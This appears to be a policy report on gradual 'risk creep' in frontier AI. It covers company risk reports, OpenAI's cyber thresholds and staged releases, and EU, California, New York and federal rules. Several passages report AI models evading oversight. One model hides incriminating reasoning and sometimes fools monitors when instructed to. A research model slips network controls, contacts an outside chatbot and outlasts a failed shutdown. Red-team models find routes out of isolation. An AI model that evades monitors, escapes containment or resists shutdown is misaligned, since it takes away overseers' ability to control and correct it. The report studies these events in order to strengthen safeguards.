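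The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. The published ratings therefore show an increase between February and August that disappears after the correction. If the company had compared each new model only with the original February rating, it would have unknowingly used a baseline that was too low. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, which it made because its policy requires it to review past reports as well as new models.

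### Who checks the reports

METR has done the most substantial outside review. It reviewed the 2025 pilot report, and in May 2026 it published its assessment of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR (2026) released an original review and a second version that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. Even with those changes, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

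Much of the criticism in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns the survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. As the tests saturated, Anthropic therefore replaced them with evidence that an experienced reviewer found weak, although these objections do not show that the risk was high.

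The review was also late. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and by the time it appeared, Anthropic had given selected organisations the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic aims to have outside reviewers comment within 30 days of receiving a report, which would help, but its own reports can also be out of date when published. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz approved of the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk, but remarked that its coverage date, a month before publication, now seems quite a while ago.

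Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report, and thinks that it should next time. Without such a request, the policy requires a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which is the one it has found hardest to measure. It must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

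## Cyber-capable models released in stages

While Anthropic was rewriting its policy, OpenAI kept the capability thresholds in its own. In November 2025, OpenAI's best model for computer attacks was still below High, the lower cybersecurity threshold. By September 2026, OpenAI was releasing a model at Critical, the upper threshold, and it had judged every release in between acceptable. These releases give some evidence on whether fixed thresholds can stop risk creep, and on the opposite view that small steps are the safest way to introduce a dangerous technology.

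### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. The model could do this by running entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

The Critical threshold is much more demanding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach it. The first is being able to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them (programs that take advantage of the flaws) with no human help. The second is being able to invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

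Both definitions describe what a model can do, regardless of what its predecessor could do, so a series of small improvements eventually meets them if the definitions stay fixed. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, the latest model scores 40, and each new model scores 5 points higher than the last. The fourth new model reaches the threshold. But if the developer raises the threshold by 5 points after every release, perhaps because the old tests have come to seem easy, no model ever reaches it.

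OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) use identical wording to define High, and the company's August and September statements on Astra use identical wording to define Critical.

Some of the definition's terms could still change in meaning. If "existing bottlenecks" meant whatever obstacles the last model had left in place, each new model could lower them a little without counting as High. OpenAI has not read the phrase that way and has continued to treat later models as High. The meaning of "hardened", its word for well-defended targets, is less clear. If defenders use AI to secure their systems, a model with the same abilities might no longer meet the definition. That would be fair if most real systems had improved, but many organisations are slow to install security updates, and a test against the best-defended targets would miss the danger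 to them.

### From below High to Critical

| Date | Model | Classification | Main evidence | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | below High | strong, but not consistent enough at exploiting web flaws | more monitoring and action against abusive accounts |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | treated as High | passed all three kinds of cyber test | layered monitoring, identity checks for frequent users of risky functions |
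| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | High, not Critical | found flaws and parts of exploits in browsers, but built no complete attack alone | detectors that read the model's internal activity, phased release |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, in development | Critical not ruled out | internal tests and expert assessments | stricter isolation, monitoring of all use with tools |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical | complete attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | stronger refusals, limited access to advanced cyber functions |

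OpenAI used three kinds of test to decide whether a model might be High. Professional-level hacking contests were one kind, CVE-Bench measured how reliably a model could find and exploit flaws in real web applications, and Cyber Range had the model attack whole simulated networks. OpenAI considered doing well on all three necessary but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lacked active defenders and much of the clutter of real ones.

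GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed on consistency. OpenAI reasoned that a model that makes even occasional mistakes cannot run large-scale attacks. The company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model was below High, but asked for harder tests, faster investment in safeguards, and a look at whether the framework should cover other routes to serious harm. The model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, also fell short on consistency.

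GPT-5.3-Codex passed, although it only matched GPT-5.2-Codex in the hacking contests and scored 90% on CVE-Bench to GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%. It was clearly better only in Cyber Range, where it passed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53%. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but classified it that way as a precaution, because it could no longer rule it out.

A developer that looked only for a large increase over the previous model would have found none on two of the three tests. OpenAI described the contest result as showing no material change. But GPT-5.2-Codex was already close to the threshold, and a gain of 3 points on CVE-Bench helped take the next model over it, which is how a fixed threshold is supposed to work.

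OpenAI then applied the classification to cheaper models. On 5 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In July, OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). An ability that first appeared in a specialised coding model in February was available five months later in a low-cost general one. A cheap model can add to the total risk by making a dangerous ability easier to obtain, even if it doesn't raise the highest level of capability. A threshold for single models does not measure this wider access.

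Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, came close to the next level without reaching it. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing Sol in phases.

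Astra built two chains of exploits that Sol could not. One broke out of a browser's protections when the browser opened a web page, and the other took full control of a hardened operating system. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that the model was. Less than ten months earlier, OpenAI's best cyber model had been below High, and the company had first treated a model as High less than seven months earlier.

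### Progress measured on unchanged tests

Measuring how much capability has changed across a series of models requires giving them all the same test. In February 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.3-Codex and earlier models on the same 15 Cyber Range scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine, GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight and GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve.

Four of the scenarios were new. GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten of the eleven older ones and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine, so the older scenarios could show little difference between models. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of the new scenarios, while both earlier models failed all four. Running old models on new tests avoids the problem of older tests becoming too easy, as long as the developer keeps the old models available and makes a comparable effort to get their best performance.

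Two sets of tests gave conflicting results on whether the cyber capability of OpenAI's models had risen. In hacking contests, OpenAI's scores almost tripled, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the same two models and found the newer one similar or slightly worse. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. However, Irregular had not made full use of a feature that lets the newer model keep working after its memory fills up.

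Astra scored 100% on another test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On the new version, Astra did much better than Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

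The research organisation Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but single releases differ by much less. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 5 points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, that lead represents more than four months of progress. Someone who compared only neighbouring releases would see a series of small differences and could miss that they add up to 28 points in two years.

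None of these scores measures risk. The index covers general ability, and risk can fall even as a purely cyber score rises, if defenders use the added capability better than attackers do. High scores also may not carry over to real attacks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any of the multi-stage attack scenarios under realistic constraints, while OpenAI was classifying the model as High. A steady rise in capability is a reason to measure the total risk again, but it cannot replace that measurement.

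### What happens after a model crosses the line

Reaching High or Critical changes which safeguards a model needs, but does not by itself prevent its release. OpenAI released Astra two days after concluding that the model was Critical, because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The thresholds therefore limit the capability that OpenAI may release without strong safeguards, but they do not limit capability overall or the sum of the risks that remain with safeguards in place.

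Some risk always remains, and a higher refusal rate does not show whether that risk went up or down. In tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%, so Sol let through nearly five times as many (41% compared with 8.5%). OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, so these are not the shares that would succeed in practice. Astra's improvement is large, but its help is also worth more to an attacker. If each successful trick did more than about five times as much damage with Astra, the total harm from such attempts would be higher than with Sol.

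Most of OpenAI's public case for Astra compares it with Sol. OpenAI describes Astra as harder to trick, better aligned and less prone to destructive mistakes than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. To its credit, OpenAI also reported an unfavourable comparison. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. That weakens one of the safeguards a Critical model depends on, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra broke safety rules more often in ordinary use.

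The more serious gap is that OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. A successor twice as good at attacking computers would also be Critical, so no threshold would force OpenAI to stop and reconsider. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, but its nearest comparison would be Astra, which it had already approved. A fixed threshold can interrupt a series of small increases once, but the increases can accumulate again above the highest threshold.

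### The case for small steps

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively more capable models instead of developing a very powerful one in private and releasing it all at once. It argues that gradual release lets developers learn from real use and gives society time to adapt.

Suppose models now score 40 and will eventually score 80, and that some unexpected danger first appears at 55. A company that moves up 5 points at a time would first encounter the danger in a model that scores 55, when it is probably still mild, while a company that jumps straight to 80 would encounter it in a far more powerful model. Small steps also make evidence about the last model more useful for judging the next, because less has changed between them.

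OpenAI followed this approach with Codex, its coding agent. It first launched the online version with no internet access, partly because malicious text on websites can hijack an agent. Users said they understood the risks and wanted more flexibility, so OpenAI let them choose which sites the agent could reach, but kept the connection off by default. OpenAI learned from how people used the product, but this kind of feedback is likely to be biased, because customers who find a restriction annoying will complain quickly, while the people a hijacked agent might harm may never be customers.

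The best evidence for learning in stages comes from a model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company gave some of its staff a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. They saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's training. Laboratory tests might not have found these problems, so OpenAI was right to begin with limited use. But only staff used the model, so a company can get much of this benefit before public release.

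The older practice of staged release had a similar purpose. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. It used the intervals to look for problems. The essay *Staged release* notes that the term has since become vaguer. For models available only through a developer's service, staged release can mean starting with a weaker version, with fewer users or with some functions switched off.

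According to the essay, staged release probably adds little when each model is only slightly better than the last, because the change is already gradual. It would probably matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, or if companies are bad at testing models and preventing abuse. By 2026, both conditions had become much more plausible in cybersecurity.

From the outside, the GPT-2 releases look like the trick of splitting one large increase in risk into several acceptable ones. The difference, as with Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, is whether the developer looks for problems between stages and is willing to cancel the next one. Being able to undo the last stage also helps. OpenAI could not recall the GPT-2 weights it had published, but the model was too weak for this to matter much.

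Another objection is that society can get used to a risk without becoming any safer from it. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to push people to give AI systems more and more autonomy and authority, because each transfer is useful to whoever makes it. Iterative deployment justifies a series of releases only if people use the time between them to build defences, and a lack of public alarm does not show that they have.

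### The head start for defenders

Policy writers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after eight months, defenders with early access to the closed model have up to eight months to find and repair flaws before every attacker can use the same capability to look for them. This delay can help even if the capability eventually spreads, provided defenders use the time well.

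OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, similarly describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period when AI could give defenders an advantage that may not last. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had already predicted that cyber abilities would spread quickly and that helping defenders would matter more in the medium term than restricting access.

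A buffer has to give defenders enough time to adapt. Suppose they need three months to absorb each new level of capability, and a new level arrives every two months. They will be two levels behind after a year and four behind after two years. The backlog grows even though each release may come with a reasonable head start. It would grow more slowly if one repair protected against several levels at once, or if better models also sped up the repairs, as OpenAI hopes. But in its October paper, OpenAI also blames decades-old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which organisations will not fix in a few months.

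On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way, and that OpenAI was preparing a cyber product for a small group of partners. OpenAI had opened a programme for trusted defenders in February, so it was not simply copying Anthropic. Both companies were moving towards more restricted access at about the same time, the opposite of the race to the bottom that critics fear.

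Mythos Preview gave defenders only a short lead. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June and said that Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as much text. A rival had caught up on that one test in less than three months. Anthropic could decide how long to restrict its own model, but the length of defenders' lead depended on how soon other developers caught up.

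Sol also began with restricted access. OpenAI said it had shown its plans to the US government before the launch and, at the government's request, started with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. The preview had lasted less than six weeks when OpenAI published the system card for the wider release on 9 July. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and argued that government control over access should not become the default, since it keeps the best tools from the defenders and businesses that need them.

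That objection is fair if attackers already have equivalent tools. If they don't, giving only selected defenders access for a few weeks creates the needed buffer, though its value depends on whether the government chooses the right defenders. A few large technology companies can protect much of the software in wide use, but they can't protect a hospital running an old system that nobody has updated.

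The US government also restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later lifted the restrictions. On 22 June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described Anthropic as still "in limbo" with the government. That same day, OpenAI was giving vetted security companies and researchers a more capable and more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Restricting one developer does not stop the total capability available to defenders or attackers from growing while others keep releasing models. If officials want to control the length of a buffer, they have to consider together all the models with the relevant ability.

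Astra's staged release was even shorter for most of its functions. OpenAI first offered the model on 3 September to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and planned to give it to paying users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a wider group of defenders to follow. This seems better than delaying the whole model, because most users don't need the dangerous functions, but it works only as long as the safeguards on the public version hold.

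There is much less evidence about what defenders did with the time. OpenAI offered its security research agent free to selected open-source projects, and it was reporting the two new flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers. However, in its announcements about Astra, OpenAI did not say how many flaws defenders fixed during the earlier limited releases, or how quickly. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a six-week buffer was long enough, or whether a stage reduced the risk or only postponed it. A developer could publish the number of serious flaws found and repaired during each limited release, and delay the next stage until most of the repairs were in use.

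None of these classifications appears to have depended on rivals' models. OpenAI placed Sol below Critical because of what it failed to do to two browsers, and Astra at Critical because of what it managed to do. OpenAI used the comparison with Mythos Preview to advertise Sol's efficiency, not to justify weaker safeguards, which its clause on rivals might have allowed. Rivals did influence the company's thinking, however. At an August briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for the same developments outside OpenAI, Axios reported.

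### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026, first after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It stopped running frontier models in its research computing clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet through their tools, and examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. The evidence that Astra might be Critical emerged during this slowdown and led to more restrictions. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

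The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had focused on the work the company considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs and its employees' use of frontier models, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. The company says that if monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

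The rule uses Sol as a fixed baseline. It covers every later model with Sol's abilities, however small the advance over the previous model, and it still applies once such models become ordinary. This rule, which governs the company's internal work, is clearer than any comparable limit the company has set for releases.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, both companies were giving some models to selected partners first and delaying others, but neither stopped development.

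The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, testing them and running them with tools. It also decided to abandon that model's training run and start a new one with better alignment.

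This happened after the August improvements, which included stronger isolation from the internet. The two failures show that a developer can strengthen its safeguards at every step and still fail to keep up with its models' capabilities. They do not show that OpenAI's precautions were useless, because the failures were different and the second did little known damage. A comparison with the previous month would have shown real improvements in monitoring and controls, but not that the controls were still inadequate for what the newest model could do.

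The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then moved frontier training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways out of isolated machines and new routes to the internet, which OpenAI could close before a less cooperative model used them. This is a good use of a dangerous capability, and another small piece of evidence that defenders can benefit from it. By November, a central system could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

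Incidents and the first signs that Astra was Critical caused both pauses. Nobody had added up the risk from the models released since February and found it too high. The pauses were temporary and concerned the danger from models still in development, while Sol, Luna and the other models already in use kept adding to the total risk.

### A safety case for each training run

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because AI models can develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of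 those industries. In November it reported that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must now pass a review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release.

A safety case has an advantage over a test of marginal risk because the developer must argue that the system is safe enough, and showing that it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one does not establish that. If the developer must make this argument before it continues training, it also cannot avoid scrutiny by splitting the finished model into several small releases.

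But a developer can build a safety case from comparisons with its previous model, as Anthropic did with some of its ratings. Reviewers could guard against this by requiring a complete new argument at regular intervals or, as Anthropic's old policy did, whenever a model differed by a set amount from the last fully assessed one.

Each assessment also still covers a single model or training run. A company with ten models in use could write a convincing safety case for each without having to mention their total risk.

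## Laws that decide what counts as a new release

A law that requires companies to assess new AI models must also define how much a model has to change before it counts as new. If every small correction counted, companies would write more reports than any regulator could read, but if only large changes count, a company can make many small ones without ever having to assess their combined effect. The European Union and California already have rules on this, New York's are due to take effect in January 2027, and three bills before Congress would go further.

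### The EU's shortcut for similar models

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale dangers to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet these obligations. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. Following the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The obligations took effect in August 2025, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

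Before putting a model on the market, a company that follows the Code must carry out a full assessment. It identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. After the assessment, it sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Every company has to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

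A company can skip some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It makes this claim for one danger at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. There are three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
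3. The company knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as errors in measurement.

A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent evaluators for that danger, and the company doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it after release. The company must still explain the comparison in its Model Report, so the AI Office can object.

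The shortcut makes sense for a cheaper, weaker version of a fully tested model. But because it allows minor increases, it can also apply to a slightly stronger model.

### Whether one comparison can rest on another

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

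The Code does not specify whether a model assessed through the shortcut can become the reference for the next one. The text better supports the strict reading, that it cannot. A newer reference must have completed the full assessment, and another passage describes the shortcut as leaving parts of that assessment "exempted and/or reduced", so a model assessed this way does not seem to have completed it. But a company could reply that the exemptions are themselves part of the process. For example, the rule on independent evaluators contains its own exception for similar models, so a company that properly uses the exception has done everything the rule requires.

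Suppose a company has fully assessed a model that scores 50 on a test of hacking ability. It then releases five more models, each scoring 2 points higher than the last, and treats a score up to 4 points above the reference model's as a minor increase.

| Model | Score | Lead over the last fully assessed model | Strict reading | Lead over the previous model | If comparisons can chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
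| 1 | 52 | 2 | shortcut | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 54 | 4 | shortcut | 2 | shortcut |
| 3 | 56 | 6 | full assessment | 2 | shortcut |
| 4 | 58 | 2 | shortcut | 2 | shortcut |
| 5 | 60 | 4 | shortcut | 2 | shortcut |

(The third column follows the strict reading, under which model 3 becomes the new reference.)

On the strict reading, a model that takes the shortcut is never more than 4 points ahead of a fully assessed one. If models that took the shortcut can serve as references for later ones, forming a chain of comparisons as has happened with medical devices in the United States, the fifth model is 10 points ahead of the last fully assessed one, and the company has not had to let an independent evaluator test any of the five for hacking ability. The AI Office could still object, and the company might find grounds for concern, but the test scores alone would never stop the series. The Office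 could rule out such chains with one sentence of guidance stating that only fully assessed models can serve as new references.

Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment. The risk from this is limited because no new models can join that group, and the best models of 2026 are far too capable to count as similar to it, at least in cybersecurity. For smaller models, the group is a fixed baseline, though one that may never have had a thorough assessment.

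If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it or to complete the work it skipped. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in less than six months. A chain of references would make the problem worse, because the company would have to work out which later models relied on the unsafe one indirectly, through several intermediate comparisons.

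### Acceptable risk and modified models

Even the strict reading allows capability to rise, since each full assessment creates a new reference. How far it can rise depends on what risk the company considers acceptable. Samwald and colleagues require measurable capability tiers for each of the four dangers. The company must explain which safeguards each tier calls for and why the result is acceptable, and it may proceed only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. Anthropic's policy no longer contains such a commitment.

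At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a company whose model is already at the top of its own scale, as GPT-6 Astra is at OpenAI, would have to define another. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Both rules make it think ahead about the next few releases. But the company chooses the tiers, and it could place each new one just above its latest model. The AI Office would have to notice this and ask why.

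Late in 2025, the companies' thresholds still fell short of the measurable tiers in the Code. The Future of Life Institute compared the two and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described most of their thresholds in words rather than numbers. At Anthropic and OpenAI, it found no clear link between the thresholds and particular tests. If nobody has decided which score corresponds to a tier, a series of small gains can pass it without any one result triggering a decision. xAI did have numerical thresholds, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is easy to check, but answering the same share of restricted questions does more harm as the model's answers improve.

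The Code also covers models that change after release. A company must update its Model Report if something materially undermines its argument that the risk is acceptable. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer could do this, and so could a serious incident or a better testing method. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before offering the changed model.

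Small updates might each fall short of "materially", so the Code also sets a deadline. A company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the models' capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed since the last report. Any such change counts, even if it is not material. If a company released an update every month and each added 1 point, it would still have to do a new assessment after six months and explain why a model 6 points stronger was acceptable.

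But the six-month rule has an exception for models that are similarly safe to a reference model with respect to every danger the company has identified. Slightly stronger models are the most likely to qualify. If each model that qualifies can serve as the reference for the next, the exception removes the rule's protection against a series of small upgrades, where it would be most useful.

The definition of a model also changes with the purpose. In a full assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few safeguards. A company therefore can't test only its safest version. But when it compares two models to claim the shortcut, "model" means a single version. Five specialised versions could each look similar to the reference model, and nobody would have to consider what an attacker could do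 with all five. Neither definition requires the company to add up the risk from all its models.

### Rivals' models under the Code

A company can rarely use a rival's closed model as its reference. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, and about any others for which it has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. An open-weight model could meet that standard if its developer also published enough about how it works. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, came out early enough to need no full assessment, but anyone can train away its refusals, which might be a reasonable ground for doubting that its risks are acceptable.

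The Code is less clear on whether a company can call its model's risk acceptable because rivals offer something just as dangerous. It has no exception like OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, and it refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model", which suggests absolute risk. But it also says the danger from weapons includes significantly lowering the barriers attackers face, without giving a baseline, and it suggests studying the capabilities of other available models. A company could therefore slip into using a moving baseline without breaking any explicit rule.

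The Code explicitly uses a moving baseline for protection against theft, exempting a model from its security measures if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. As with Google DeepMind's similar rule, this is reasonable for theft. But the security measures also include isolating a model so that it can't copy itself out of the company's computers, and the existence of a stronger open model doesn't prevent that. The company would still have to keep the risk of losing control acceptable, but it wouldn't have to use those specific measures.

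The AI Act has a moving element of its own. It defines systemic risk by reference to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Taken alone, that definition would let a model drop out as others overtook it, even though it remained just as dangerous. (The Act also uses other criteria, including the amount of computing power used in training.)

### California and New York

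California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. To determine whether a model is covered, developers must add up the operations from the original training run and any later training that materially changes the model. If the first run takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the developer adds three later rounds of 1 × 10²⁵ each, the third round brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

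The law sets no numerical threshold for deciding when a changed model needs a new report. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could compare each update with the last version it reported on, which would catch a gradual rise in risk, or with last month's version, which might not. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but this only enforces the definition the developer chose, even if it is weak.

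SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk in its report, but does not set a maximum level for that risk.

SB 53 sets a better baseline than most company policies. A developer may leave out the risk from information that people can already find in similar form, but only if they can find it somewhere other than a foundation model (the broad type of AI model that includes chatbots), such as in a textbook. A company therefore can't leave out this risk just because a rival's chatbot already provides the information.

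The definition of catastrophic risk is less suited to accumulating harm, because it covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Twenty separate attacks that each killed ten people would not count, though together they would kill 200. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that New York's law has the same "single incident" wording, while a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, omitted it.

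SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports. Because the duty does not depend on a release, it can cover a system that a company keeps to itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2, and changes too small to require a public report. Officials with four quarterly summaries can compare the last with the first if the developer measures the risk the same way each time. But the duty covers only assessments the developer has made, and the law does not require a similar quarterly summary for models in public use.

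New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53. It uses the same trigger for transparency reports and has similar rules for reporting on internal use, so it has the same advantages and gap. A company that writes a lenient definition of "substantially modified" for California can probably use it in New York too.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looked at SB 53 a year after it passed. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The study calls the law a critical first step and notes that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But California still has basic choices to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort through incident reports. It also needs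 more capacity for evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

The first year has therefore done more to get information out of companies than to check it. This matters for risk creep because each company mainly sees its own models. A state office that received every company's reports could look for rising risk across companies, but it would need the staff and a legal mandate.

### The bills before Congress

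*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main federal proposals in early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Rule for release | Limit on the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a model | no |
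| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | government approval before release | no |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside companies | government standards before internal or public use | regulator could require one |

The July revision of the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, required a transparency report for each "new or substantially modified" model, the same trigger as California's, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The June draft instead defined "material modification" and "substantial modification" separately, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Two grades of change could be useful if the smaller one led to a quick check and the larger one to a full assessment, but they would not help with accumulating risk unless regulators also added the smaller changes together.

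Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement would give one public body a view of every developer's releases, which no company has. That body could refuse a model because the total risk was already too high, even if the model itself added little risk. But requiring government approval does not by itself change the baseline, so the body could also do what companies have done and approve each model because it is only slightly riskier than the last one approved.

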